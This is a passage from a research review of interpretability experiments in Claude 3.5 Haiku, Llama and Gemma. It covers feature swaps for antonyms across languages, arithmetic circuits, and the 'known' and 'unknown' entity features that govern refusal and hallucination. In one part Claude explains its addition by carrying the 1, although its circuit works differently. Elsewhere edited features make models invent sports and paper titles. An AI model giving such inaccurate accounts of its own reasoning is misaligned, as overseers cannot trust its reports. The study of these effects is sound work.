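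Suppressing the antonym features may account for part of the result, however. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) inhibited features for "opposite" in the same French prompt and injected nothing. The model began to predict "petit" and loose synonyms such as "peu" (little) and "faible" (weak). Without a signal to reverse the adjective, the model seems to fall back on a word close to it, much as it named other state capitals when Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features. Kamath and colleagues' edit differed from the one in the swap, so the comparison is only suggestive. If Lindsey and colleagues kept the inhibition constant while they raised the injection, the threshold at 4 would show that suppression alone wasn't enough.

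The synonym features do not appear to be the antonym features with the sign reversed, which would make injecting one group another way of inhibiting the other. If they were, the decoder vectors of the two groups would point in opposite directions and have strongly negative inner products, but the lowest inner product is only slightly below zero. The inner products between the two groups' encoder vectors are all positive, which means that both groups tend to respond to similar inputs.

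### From "small" to "hot"

For the word swap, Lindsey and colleagues edited features on the adjective ("small", "petit" or "小"). They took the replacement features from the English sentence with "hot" in place of "small". Many early features respond to one of these words, so the researchers chose the ones with the most influence on the answer in the graph, which represent the size aspect of "small" and the temperature aspect of "hot". When they replaced the size features with the temperature features, the model gave the opposite of "hot" in each language.

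The word swap is the most informative of the three. If the injected features only promoted the word they came from, the model would have output "hot". Suppressing "small" would not by itself explain why it produced a temperature word. The model seems to have applied the operation in the prompt to a word that the prompt doesn't contain.

But "hot" and "cold" are also closely associated, so the model might get from one to the other without treating the request as one for an opposite. Swapping two parts at once would help to separate these explanations. If researchers injected "hot" and also replaced the antonym features with synonym features, a model that combines the parts should say something like "warm", whereas association alone could still lead to "cold". Lindsey and colleagues report changing one part at a time, so their results show that each part can be changed by itself, but not that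 the model can handle any combination.

The method also depends on finding features that represent the word well. Zahedi and colleagues' antonym swaps in Gemma-3 (4B) seem to have failed because the features they found did not.

### Changing the language

The features that indicate the language are in the first few layers, at the last token. Lindsey and colleagues grouped them by language, combining features for an opening quotation mark with features for the start of a document. When they replaced the original language's group with another language's, the model gave the word for "large" in the new language.

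The whole prompt was still in the original language. The model therefore doesn't have to answer in the language of the adjective, and it must represent "large" in a form it can express in more than one language. If it went straight from "petit" to "grand", the new language features would have nothing to translate.

### How much do the languages share?

The synonym and "hot" features came from English and worked in French and Chinese, which is good evidence that the languages share circuitry. However, of the 27 features in the multilingual groups, only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs, although 20 were active on all three prompts.

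Pruning can remove a feature that is active on a prompt if it has too little influence on the answer. The model therefore seems to represent much the same information in the three languages but to rely on somewhat different parts of it in each. The count of 10 probably understates how much of the computation is shared, because a feature just below the cut-off in one language counts as missing. The count of 20 probably overstates it, because it covers only features that the researchers had already placed in multilingual groups.

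*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar mixture in Gemma-2 (2B). The model uses much the same components across languages, but when the researchers grouped the circuits for individual prompts by similarity, circuits for prompts in the same language fell together. Circuits also differed more between languages that are further apart in grammar or ancestry.

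For a broader measure, Lindsey and colleagues took paragraphs on many topics, had Claude translate them into French and Chinese, and recorded which features were active anywhere in each version. They then calculated

overlap = features active in both versions ÷ features active in either version

and compared the result with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs. Features in the first and last layers were highly specific to one language, while those in the middle were much more often shared. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than a smaller model did, and its advantage was especially large for English and Chinese and for French and Chinese, which have no common alphabet.

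In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Jermyn and Gurnee report that the overlap between English and French features also grows with the length of the sample. To find out why, they compared the first and last sentences of matching paragraphs. The last sentences shared more features than the first, although average sentence length doesn't vary with position. In unrelated paragraphs, the last sentences shared fewer. Jermyn and Gurnee take this as evidence that the model builds a fuller representation of the meaning as it processes more text, though they present the finding as preliminary. If they are right, prompts as short as the three about "small" may understate how much the model can share between languages.

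### English as the default

The circuit is skewed toward English. The "say large" features often promote English words such as "large" and "big" directly, and more strongly than the equivalent words in other languages. French and Chinese answers depend more on features that represent both a word and a language.

A weaker signal is also enough to produce English output. The features for an English quotation mark have only a weak and mixed direct effect on "say large". Instead, they suppress features that both hold back the English word and promote its foreign equivalents. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the representation is multilingual but English is its default output.

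An experiment by Hanna and colleagues in Gemma-2 (2B) fits this account. They gave the model a Spanish sentence about the sport Michael Jordan plays, which it normally continues with "baloncesto en la NBA". The graph contained separate groups of features for basketball and for Spanish. They set the Spanish features to −2 times their normal activation throughout the text, except at the beginning-of-text marker. The model then continued in English with "basket for the Boston Celtics", although they hadn't injected any English features.

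This result suggests that swaps into English are weaker evidence than swaps out of it, although it comes from only one prompt and the edit is not a swap. Suppressing the original language may be enough to produce English, regardless of the injected features, but it can't explain a Chinese answer to an English prompt.

A model can default to English output without thinking in English, and Lindsey and colleagues cite conflicting research on whether models do think in English. Schut and colleagues found that models favour English representations, while Wendler and colleagues found representations that are multilingual but closest to English. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) tested whether English is necessary by training a small model on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English. Its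 features were most multilingual in the middle layers, as in models trained mainly on English. Shared representations therefore don't require English, even if a model trained mostly on English leans towards it.

They also report that 77 to 84 per cent of the features specific to another language are specific to English too, depending on how much English was in the training text. These percentages can't be correct under their definition, which counts a feature as specific to a language only if at least half the passages that activate it are in that language. A feature could then qualify for two languages only if its passages were split exactly evenly between them.

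### The gap in the antonym circuit

The graph doesn't show how the antonym features help turn "small" into "large". Lindsey and colleagues infer that these features act partly by changing where the model's attention heads attend. An attribution graph treats attention patterns as fixed, so it leaves this step out. The researchers therefore describe the French circuit as a kind of counterexample to their method.

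Kamath and colleagues developed a way to fill the gap. To determine how much information to copy from one token to another, an attention head computes a score for the pair:

score = qᵀ M k

Here q is the model's internal vector at the later token, k is its vector at the earlier token, and M is a matrix of fixed weights belonging to the head. Kamath and colleagues break both vectors down into features with sparse autoencoders. If feature i has activation aᵢ and direction vᵢ at the later token, and feature j has activation bⱼ and direction wⱼ at the earlier one, the score becomes

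score = Σ aᵢ bⱼ (vᵢᵀ M wⱼ) + a remainder

where the sum runs over every pair of features, and the remainder covers constant terms and whatever the autoencoders miss. Researchers can then list the pairs that contribute most. They also calculate how much each head contributes to each arrow in the graph, which shows which heads are worth examining.

In the French prompt, a limited set of attention heads mediates the step from "small" to "large". "Opposite" features at the later token and adjective features at the earlier one contribute to these heads' attention scores. Inhibiting the "opposite" features on the later token's side of the score calculation greatly reduced the prediction of "large" in French and led to predictions of "petit", "peu" and "faible". Inhibiting the adjective features on the earlier token's side had a similar but smaller effect.

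This supports the idea that the operation depends on attention. It also fits an earlier guess by the Anthropic researchers that some heads reverse the meaning of what they copy, so that "small" features at one token become "large" features at another. But the evidence comes from one sentence, and the scores only partly explain attention, because how much a head attends to a token depends on how that token's score compares with the others.

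### How the synonym swap could work with frozen attention

The synonym swap is puzzling if Lindsey and colleagues froze attention at its pattern from the unedited run, as Ameisen and colleagues did in their interventions. The edit is at the last token, but the attention heads copy their information from the adjective. With attention frozen, the heads would have kept copying "large" to the last token whether or not the antonym features were active. Yet the "say large" features became less active, and the model named a synonym.

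Attention may have been free to change in this experiment, in which case the heads could have stopped attending to the adjective in the way that produces its opposite. Alternatively, attention may have been frozen, with the edit working through the MLPs at the last token. The antonym features may also promote "say large" directly, so a negative multiple would work against it, and synonym features at 6 times their usual activation may have outweighed what the heads still contributed.

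The published accounts don't show which of these happened. Constrained patching, the technique Lindsey and colleagues used, is compatible with either treatment of attention. Running the swap once with attention frozen and once with it free would answer the question. If the synonym appeared only when attention was free, the operation would depend on the step the graph omits. If it also appeared with attention frozen, the MLPs could make at least part of the change by themselves.

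The other two swaps don't raise this problem. In the word swap, the heads can keep attending to the adjective and read "hot" there instead of "small". In the language swap, the edited features are already at the last token, where later layers can read them without any change in attention.

Freezing attention can also make an edit seem more effective than it would be in ordinary use. In another task, where Claude has to repeat the name "Sally" after "Aunt", Kamath and colleagues had to edit roughly 3 to 10 per cent of the attention heads. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, they needed to edit fewer than half as many. They suspect that the other heads normally compensate when some stop attending to the name.

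No one had reproduced the attention method on an open model by August 2025, according to the joint report by Lindsey and colleagues with researchers at other organisations. The report does include a graph of the French antonym prompt in Gemma-2 (2B).

### Antonym circuits in open-weight models

Arora and colleagues looked for the operation, the word and the language among the neurons of Llama 3.1 (8B) Instruct. They asked the model for the opposites of six words ("big", "small", "fast", "slow", "hot" and "cold") in nine languages, for a total of 54 prompts. For each neuron, they measured how well its contribution to the answer distinguished one language or one word from the rest.

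They found hundreds of neurons that strongly indicated the language and tens that indicated the word or its general category, such as temperature. The word neurons were in the early and middle layers, and the category neurons were only in the middle layers. The language neurons were spread throughout the model, with most in the last layers. No single neuron controlled the output language.

Arora and colleagues found no neuron that represented "antonym" in general, although they had found a "say a capital" neuron in the capitals task that was active on every prompt. The operation could be spread over many neurons. It could also act mainly through attention, in which case their method would miss it, as an attribution graph would, because both hold attention fixed when tracing a circuit. They ran no swaps on these prompts, so the results are evidence that the model represents the word and the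 language separately but don't show that it can recombine them.

Harrasse and colleagues compared antonym circuits across languages in their own small models, using the prompt *The opposite of "men" is*. In the model trained on 90 per cent English, the Arabic circuit lacked a group of features for men and women that was present in most of the other languages, and the model answered incorrectly. Adding the missing group corrected the answer. The researchers describe this group as competing with another that copies "men" from the prompt, and they tried strengths from 1 to 30 for the first and from −1 to −30 for the second. The experiment shows that a shared group can produce an Arabic answer, but it is weaker evidence that the model finds antonyms in Arabic by the same steps, because a strong injection of features for men and women could promote "women" directly.

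### Language swaps in open-weight models

Harrasse and colleagues also tried a language swap. Their own models have at most 178 million parameters and were trained on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. They found early-layer features for the output language on only some prompts, including the one about "men", but every graph had a group of language features in the last layers. A few of these are active on more than half of all tokens in their language. Features that general are unlikely to promote one particular word, so if the right word appears in the new language, its meaning must come from elsewhere in the model.

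The researchers set the late features for one language to zero and added the late features for another, using their activations from a translated prompt. The correct word in the new language then ranked much higher among the model's predictions. Making it the top prediction usually took further edits or a search for the right intervention strength.

This falls short of the result in Claude, where the output changed to the expected word. But the initial edit was much weaker than the one in the synonym swap because it used features at their ordinary level, and very small models may have weaker links between a meaning and its word in each language. The two language swaps also edited opposite ends of the model, so the small-model experiment does not closely replicate the one in Claude.

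Other researchers select language features by a fixed rule, which makes it easier to test many sentences. *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025) uses existing sparse autoencoders for Gemma models. It compares feature activations on 1,000 English sentences and their translations, then selects the three features with the largest average difference in each direction. With that many sentences, differences in subject matter should mostly cancel out, leaving differences in language.

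*Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) changes the language with a steering vector, but adds the vector only at tokens where the two leading features for the original language are active. This protects text in other languages from unwanted changes. Because the features only determine where the vector is added, and the vector is calculated separately, a successful edit is weak evidence that the model itself uses those features to select its output language.

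A language swap may also fail because of the features themselves. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) argues that autoencoders trained only on English learn features that matter in English, while their features for other languages are weak or missing. Injecting a "French" feature from such an autoencoder might only add something that tends to accompany French. Harrasse and colleagues avoided this by training their transcoders on equal amounts of text in each language.

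Neither Hanna and colleagues nor Harrasse and colleagues give success rates for individual pairs of languages, and these might well differ. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) tested how well interventions on grammar transfer from one language to another, in tasks such as making words agree in number or gender. In every model and construction tested, the interventions transferred better between languages with similar syntax. Transfer was no worse overall in larger models, but in the agreement tasks it depended slightly more on how similar the languages were.

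If models share meanings more widely than grammar, this result is compatible with the apparently conflicting finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more features between English and Chinese than a smaller model does. Completing *The opposite of "small" is* takes a single adjective and very little grammar, so it may be an unusually easy case for swaps between distant languages.

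## Does swapping number features change a sum as the circuit predicts?

In the one arithmetic swap Anthropic has described, Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer changed from 1995 to 1998, as predicted. Anthropic's other arithmetic tests only suppress features. They support the claim that the model computes a sum's rough size and last digit along separate paths, but they don't show that researchers can predict exactly which wrong answer an edit will produce. In open-weight models, experimenters have changed a single chosen digit in 15 to 69 per cent of sums, and the whole sum almost every time.

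Arithmetic is a useful test because an answer can be partly right. For example, an edit that turns 95 into 98 changes the last digit but not the tens digit.

### The circuit for 36 + 59

Ameisen and colleagues traced the prompt "calc: 36+59=", which Claude completes with 95. In the graph, features for the rough size of each number activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60. That feature activates another for sums near 92. Meanwhile, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that pair of endings, which activates "the sum ends in 5". A third path carries the size of the sum at moderate precision. All three paths activate features for sums ending in 95, which promote the answer.

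A rough estimate of the sum is enough because the last digit determines which nearby number is correct. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, and the next closest, 85, is 7 away. The model never has to carry the 1 from 6 + 9 = 15, since the estimate already includes it. But when Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it got 95, it described the method taught in school, including carrying the 1.

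The circuit doesn't seem specific to these two numbers. Ameisen and colleagues examined the fixed weights between features that are active on two-digit sums and found the same general arrangement. But those weights belong to the transcoder, so they can't confirm that the model itself adds this way.

### Why the circuit needs a lookup step

Ameisen and colleagues call the feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" a lookup-table feature, because it works like one entry in a memorised addition table. It might seem unnecessary, since a "sum is 5" feature could read the two numbers directly. A single feature can't do this, however, because it only adds up contributions from its inputs and becomes active if the total exceeds a threshold. If u(x) is the contribution of the first number and v(y) that of the second, then

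input(x, y) = u(x) + v(y) − threshold

and therefore

input(1, 4) + input(2, 3) = input(1, 3) + input(2, 4)

because both sides contain the same four contributions and the same two thresholds. A feature for sums of 5 should be active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, which makes the left side positive. At least one term on the right must then be positive too, so the feature would also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, whose sums are 4 and 6. This is the parallelogram constraint.

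A feature for one pair of endings doesn't have this problem. Suppose "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" each contribute 1 and the threshold is 1.5 (invented numbers). The feature then activates only when both are present. A feature in a later layer can combine the features for all pairs whose sum ends in 5, such as 6 and 9 or 7 and 8.

### Suppressing one part of the sum

Ameisen and colleagues tested the circuit by setting one group of features at a time to the negative of its normal activation. Suppressing either the "ends in 6" or the "ends in 9" features disabled the whole last-digit path, including the lookup features and the "sum ends in 5" features, but left the size path mostly intact. Suppressing the rough-size features of either number did the reverse.

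Some of these changes in later features were bound to match the graph, so the model's answers are better evidence. With "ends in 6" suppressed, Claude confidently answered 98. The tens digit was still correct, and the last digit, 8, is what adding the remaining 9 to itself gives (9 + 9 = 18).

By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should leave Claude adding 6 to itself. Since 6 + 6 = 12, the answer should be 92, but Claude answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues note this discrepancy and warn that "such numerology must be taken with a grain of salt".

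The caution is justified, because the graph doesn't imply that the model will count the remaining digit twice. It implies only that the model will lose the last digit and keep the size, and both 98 and 91 fit that. If the last digit were random after an edit, at least one of the two answers would match the doubling rule 19 per cent of the time. Setting the features to negative values also did more than remove a digit.

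The tens digit in 98 also shows that the label "near 92" is incomplete. If the model combined an estimate of 92 with a final digit of 8, the natural answer would be 88, which is closer to 92 than 98 is. A more precise signal, perhaps from the moderate-precision path, must have kept the answer in the nineties.

Edits further along the circuit had less definite results. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the lookup features, the model's predictions spread over a range of about 5 instead of settling on one wrong number. Suppressing the features for sums ending in 95 spread the predictions more widely. This is roughly what one would expect if the model still had an estimate of the sum's size but had lost the last digit.

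The inhibition tests are good evidence that the paths are separable, at least for this sum. But to control the result exactly, researchers have to supply a new digit as well as suppress the old one.

### A hidden sum in a citation

Lindsey and colleagues noticed that the lookup feature for 6 and 9 is also active in ordinary documents that don't look like arithmetic. In a table of astronomical measurements, for example, it is active where a period began at minute 6 and the earlier periods lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next entry should be about 45.

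The swap experiment used a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, at the point where the model has to give the year. *Polymer* dates from 1960, so a volume's year is 1959 plus its number, which gives 1995 for volume 36. The graph contained five features from the circuit for plain sums, and features for journals founded around 1960 and journals founded in a year ending in 0.

When the researchers replaced the "6 plus 9" features with "9 plus 9" features, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. The new last digit matches 9 + 9 = 18, and it is the digit the model should give for volume 39, since 1959 + 39 = 1998. The rest of the year should stay the same, because 36 and 39 are close enough that the same estimate of the sum's size works for both.

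This is better evidence than the 98 in the plain sum because the circuit predicts the new digit before the edit, so the researchers don't have to find a pattern afterwards. It also shows that the lookup features don't depend on a plus sign or an equals sign.

Suppressing "6 plus 9" on the same citation had only a weak direct effect on the output, and changed the prediction mainly through the features for the sum. This suggests that the "9 plus 9" feature doesn't simply promote any number ending in 8. If it did, the swap would provide little evidence about the later steps. Lindsey and colleagues don't report the same comparison for the injected features.

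A result from one citation doesn't show how often such a swap works, and changing the decade would be a harder test than changing 1995 to 1998. The swap also doesn't test how the model gets from the journal's name to 1959. As with Dallas and Austin, the model might also remember the answer, which here is the year of this article.

### Heuristics, clocks and lookup tables

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), an earlier paper, proposes that models add using a "bag of heuristics", a collection of neurons that each follow a simple rule. One neuron might respond to answers in a certain range, and another to answers with a certain remainder when divided by 5. Together the rules favour the right answer, though no single neuron solves the sum. Ameisen and colleagues found features much like these and regard their circuit as broadly in agreement with this account.

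*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) proposes that models represent each number as a point on a helix and add with a "Clock" algorithm, which works like turning the hands of several clocks with different numbers of hours. On a ten-hour clock, 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. The angles add to 540 degrees, a full turn plus 180 degrees, which lands on 5, the last digit of 15. A hundred-hour clock gives the rough size of the sum in the same way.

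The two accounts are more compatible than their titles make them sound. Ameisen and colleagues point out that their features resemble high- and low-precision versions of the clocks. But some important features, such as those for numbers beginning with 9, don't correspond to a position on any clock.

It is less clear whether the lookup table is real. According to the joint report by Lindsey and colleagues with researchers at other organisations, transcoders can "shatter" a geometric structure because they are trained to preserve information but not its shape. The lookup features could then be fragments of one smooth rotation. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* gives some support to this worry. GPT-2 had to complete a phrase about a war that began in 1711 with a later year. The transcoder's features were active on a narrower range of years than earlier work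 on the same task suggested.

The citation swap can't show which of the two accounts is correct. Replacing "6 plus 9" with "9 plus 9" changes the last digit of the sum from 5 to 8, so both accounts predict 1998.

### Replacing one digit in open-weight models

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) changed individual digits on a larger scale, using neurons instead of transcoder features. They used three-digit sums in models that write a three-digit answer as a single token and so must produce all the digits at once. For each position (units, tens and hundreds), they selected the neurons whose activations best distinguished one pair of digits from another.

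They then replaced the selected neurons' activations in one sum, the target, with those from another, the donor. In their example, the target is 347 + 231 = 578 and the donor is 261 + 512 = 773. Replacing the units neurons should give 573, with the donor's last digit and the target's other two. The table shows how often the answer changed to exactly the predicted number across 200 pairs of sums.

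| Model | Units replaced | Tens replaced | Hundreds replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B) | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 (7B) | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

These rates are far above what changing the answer at random would give, and the other digits mostly stayed the same. In Llama 3 (8B), replacing the units neurons raised the probability of the intended answer by 31 percentage points. It also raised the probability of an answer with both the donor's units and tens digits by 11 points, so the two digits aren't perfectly separated.

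The edits were also much less selective than a feature swap. In Llama 3 (8B), about 60 per cent of the neurons in an average layer belonged to one of the digit groups. Baeumel and colleagues report each group's results at the selection threshold that worked best, which somewhat inflates the rates.

Their test of carrying is the most relevant to Claude's circuit. They kept 347 + 231 = 578 as the target but took the neurons for the last digit from 347 + 415 = 762, where 7 + 5 = 12 carries a 1. If the carry came along with the last digit, the answer should be 582. Llama 3 (8B) shifted mainly towards 572, which has the new last digit but no carry. These neurons therefore seem to contain little information about the rest of the number, as in Claude.

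The models may differ in how they handle the rest of the sum. Baeumel and colleagues found partly separate neurons for tens and hundreds, while Claude's graph has features that estimate the answer's overall size. But one of their hundreds neurons responds to answers from 900 to 999, so it could represent either the hundreds digit or the answer's approximate size.

Experiments on carrying are easy to misread. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes a test in which researchers try to swap the carry between two-digit sums in a Llama model. They probably swap the tens digit of the answer instead, because that digit changes whenever the carry does in the chosen examples.

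The size of the edit needed to change an answer also varies from sum to sum. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) describes edits along a direction that represents the carry, in four sums where the digit should be 4 or 5 depending on whether the carry is 1 or 2. Two answers were correct and far from the boundary between 4 and 5, and changing them took an edit of about 0.5 in either direction. The other two were errors close to the boundary, and edits of 0.1 and 0.3 corrected them. Using an edit of 0.3 throughout would have changed only some of the answers, although the mechanism was the same.

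### Replacing a number or the whole sum

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) compared swaps of the inputs with swaps of the result in Llama 3.1 (8B). For each quantity, they trained a program to find a small part of the model's internal vector, about 16 of its 4,096 dimensions, that could be swapped between two prompts with the predicted effect. They made the swaps at the last token of the prompt, in layer 18, and tested them on pairs of sums not used in training.

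Exchanging the whole sum gave the predicted answer 97 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for exchanging only the first number and 64 per cent for only the second. As with capitals, the lower figures are more informative, because the model still has to add the new number to the old one. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the two numbers may already be partly merged by this layer, which would make either one hard to exchange alone. The lower rates therefore don't necessarily mean that the model adds unreliably.

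Like Claude in the citation, Llama uses the same mechanism outside plain sums. When the researchers moved the state representing the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February, which is month 14 if the count continues past December. Such swaps worked at least 40 per cent of the time across questions about months, weekdays and hours. In the other direction, moving the state from "six months after August" into a plain sum tended to produce 14. Swaps from months to plain sums worked in over 60 per cent of cases if answers too high by exactly 100, such as 114, are also counted. These tests cover many prompts, so they are stronger evidence of shared arithmetic than one citation.

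The addition depends heavily on 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of those in the layer. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on plain sums from 95 to 24 per cent, while setting all the layer's other neurons to zero reduced it only to 86 per cent. The 28 neurons respond periodically, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, as expected from a set of clocks.

Llama's neurons can also avoid the parallelogram constraint. Each neuron multiplies two weighted sums, and on the calendar questions one sum often responds to the starting point and the other to the number being added. So not every model needs a lookup step. However, one neuron behaves somewhat like a lookup feature, combining "the hour is a multiple of 5" with "the number added leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5".

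Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, looked for the same mechanism in transcoders trained on that layer. In one transcoder, they found 87 features that write to the part of the vector representing the sum. Removing all 87 reduced accuracy from 94 to 31 per cent, nearly as much as removing the neurons did. Sixty-three of the features closely matched single neurons.

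They regard the other 24 as artefacts of training, because removing those alone had no noticeable effect. But removing only the 63 left accuracy at 75 per cent, while removing all 87 left it at 31 per cent. The 24 features may therefore serve as a backup, which removing each group separately would not reveal.

Exact control was harder when Feucht and colleagues used directions with a clear meaning. They found these directions using only plain addition, then used them to set the clocks to a new sum. On average, the answers to calendar questions moved to the chosen target, but the researchers had to make the clock signals ten times their normal size, and the results varied from prompt to prompt. The edit worked for most targets when the question was about seven months after January, but largely failed for three months after January.

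## Does swapping "known" and "unknown" features change whether the model answers?

Editing these features can change whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question, but making the model answer seems to be easier than making it refuse. When Lindsey and colleagues activated features for known answers, the model made up a sport for a person who doesn't exist. When they activated features for unknown names, it still didn't refuse a question about Michael Jordan. Each test changed only one of the two sets of features, so they don't describe a full swap.

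### The proposed circuit

When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays and wants a one-word answer, Claude replies "Basketball". When the user asks about Michael Batkin, an invented name, Claude apologises and says it can't find a record of such a sports figure. This caution comes from its training as an assistant. The same model answers "Pickleball" when it is given only the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the chat format. Guessing makes sense for a model that predicts text, because a sentence like that nearly always ends with a sport.

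In the graph for the first word of the apology, features for sports promote the names of sports, but a stronger route leads to "I apologize". The central features in this route are a group labelled "can't answer", which is normally active where the assistant questions a premise or lacks information. Features that respond to chat prompts in general activate this group directly, so Lindsey and colleagues describe refusal as the default. "Unknown name" features also activate the group, and they too seem to be on by default whenever a name appears.

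On the Jordan prompt, the "can't answer" features are weaker or inactive. Features for Michael Jordan activate "known answer" and "known entity" features, which inhibit the "can't answer" features. A graph normally shows only active features, so the researchers found this inhibition by looking in the Jordan graph for the features that had been active on the Batkin prompt.

### Tests in both directions

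| Question about | Edit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Inject "known answer" and "known entity" | A seemingly random sport, in one case chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Inhibit "known answer" | Sometimes a word such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Inject "unknown name" | No refusal |
| A paper by Josh Batson | Inject "known answer" | A made-up answer instead of a refusal |
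| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Inhibit "known answer" and "known entity" | Eventually a refusal instead of a wrong title |

In the first result, the injected features came from the Jordan prompt, yet the model didn't settle on basketball. The features therefore seem to represent that an answer is available, not what the answer is.

The researchers injected only the "known answer" features, so the model itself had to switch off "can't answer". This revealed more about the link between the two groups than suppressing "can't answer" by hand as well would have. But the pathway for naming a sport was already active on the Batkin prompt, so almost any disruption of the apology might have led the model to name one. Injecting random features at the same strength would show whether that happened, and Lindsey and colleagues describe no such control.

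The opposite test, on Jordan, gave a weaker result. The model only sometimes produced words expressing uncertainty, and none of the quoted examples is a plain refusal. The prompt asked for a one-word answer, which may have shaped these responses, though Claude ignored that request when it apologised about Batkin.

### Papers by Batson and Karpathy

The same features affect questions about academic papers. Claude declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's researchers. No "known answer" features were active on this prompt. Injecting them reduced the activity of the "can't answer" and "unknown name" features and made Claude hallucinate, and stronger injections had a larger effect.

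When asked about Andrej Karpathy, a much better-known researcher, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features from the Jordan prompt were also active, but more weakly. When the researchers strongly inhibited these features, "can't answer" and "unknown name" became more active, and the model eventually refused.

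The Karpathy test is better evidence about ordinary hallucination than the Batson and Batkin tests, because the features were active without an injection. It suggests that the model recognised the name and treated the question as answerable, although it couldn't recall a paper by Karpathy. However, the features were only weakly active, and strongly inhibiting a weak feature can remove more than it contributed, so the test doesn't show that these features alone had prevented a refusal.

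### Why the "unknown name" injection may have failed

The failed injection surprised Lindsey and colleagues, because "unknown name" features promote "can't answer" in the graph. The result contradicts the simplest version of the circuit, in which an unknown name is enough to cause a refusal. But the individual links could still be real, because the "known answer" features remained active and were inhibiting "can't answer".

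An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the "can't answer" features become active when their total input is above zero.

| Prompt and edit | From chat format | From "unknown name" | From "known answer" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin, no edit | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Jordan, no edit | 3 | 0 | −6 | −3 |
| Jordan, inject "unknown name" | 3 | 2 | −6 | −1 |
| Jordan, inhibit "known answer" to zero | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
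| Jordan, both edits | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |

The injection fails in the third row even though every link in the circuit is real. The last row shows the full swap, which gives "can't answer" the same input it gets on the Batkin prompt. Running that swap in Claude would be a fairer test of the "unknown name" features than injecting them alone.

This explanation can't be complete, since in the example an injection above strength 1.5 would overcome the inhibition. Lindsey and colleagues generally needed strengths far above the features' normal activation to get interesting effects. They think this and the failed injection suggest that they have found only part of the mechanism.

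The injection may have failed on the Jordan prompt partly because the refusal competes with the answer itself. An apology on the Batkin prompt competes only with a general tendency to name some sport, whereas on the Jordan prompt it competes with a specific, very well-known fact, and none of the edits removes the path from Jordan to basketball. The "can't answer" features might therefore have become active without producing a refusal. Measuring their activation after the failed injection would show whether the problem arose before or after that step.

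### An earlier result in Gemma 2

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar known-name features in Gemma 2 with sparse autoencoders. They asked the model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Then they looked for features that were active on one group and not on the other, across all four types. For example, the best "known" feature responds to "Michael Jordan", and the best "unknown" feature responds to the misspelled "Michael Joordan".

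They steered the chat version of Gemma 2 (2B) on 100 questions about unknown entities. Boosting the "unknown" feature made the model refuse almost 100 per cent of the time, while boosting the "known" feature lowered the refusal rate only slightly. They compared both with the average effect of ten random features. They also altered the model's weights so that no part of it could write in the "unknown" direction, and refusals fell sharply. Each of these edits also changes only one of the two features rather than swapping them.

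The kind of name tested may explain why this result looks like the reverse of the one in Claude, where "known" features worked well and "unknown" features failed. Claude's failure was on a known name, while Gemma's near-total refusal was on unknown names, where the model already had reason to refuse. Ferrando and colleagues give one example with a known name, in which Gemma refuses a question about a famous basketball player. This shows that an "unknown" feature can cause such a refusal, but not how often.

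Their analysis of attention suggests another mechanism that may be missing from the Claude circuit. Some attention heads in Gemma copy facts from the name to the end of the prompt, and they attend less to unknown names than to known ones. Boosting the "unknown" feature reduced this attention even for known names. An "unknown" signal may therefore work partly by stopping the model from retrieving the fact, as well as by promoting an apology. If Lindsey and colleagues froze attention during their edits, as Ameisen and colleagues did, the injected "unknown name" features could not have reduced attention to the name, and "basketball" would have reached the end of the prompt as usual.

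### Exchanging values between known and unknown names

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested whether Gemma relies on those two features in ordinary use. They first confirmed that strongly boosting the "unknown" feature from the name to the end of the prompt makes the model decline more questions, with the share rising from 33 to 79 per cent. But when they set the feature to a high value from its natural range, and only at the last token of the name, the share rose by just 1.5 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

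They then paired questions about known and unknown entities and swapped a feature's value between them. They also swapped the position along a direction calculated from the average difference between the internal vectors for known and unknown entities. This second edit is the closest these studies come to a full swap, because it moves the vector away from "known" and towards "unknown", or the reverse. The table gives the change in refusals as a share of the normal difference in refusal rate between the two kinds of question, which was 28 percentage points in Gemma and 45 in Llama 3.1 (8B).

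| What they exchanged | Known name made "unknown" | Unknown name made "known" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, "unknown" feature | 12% | 7% |
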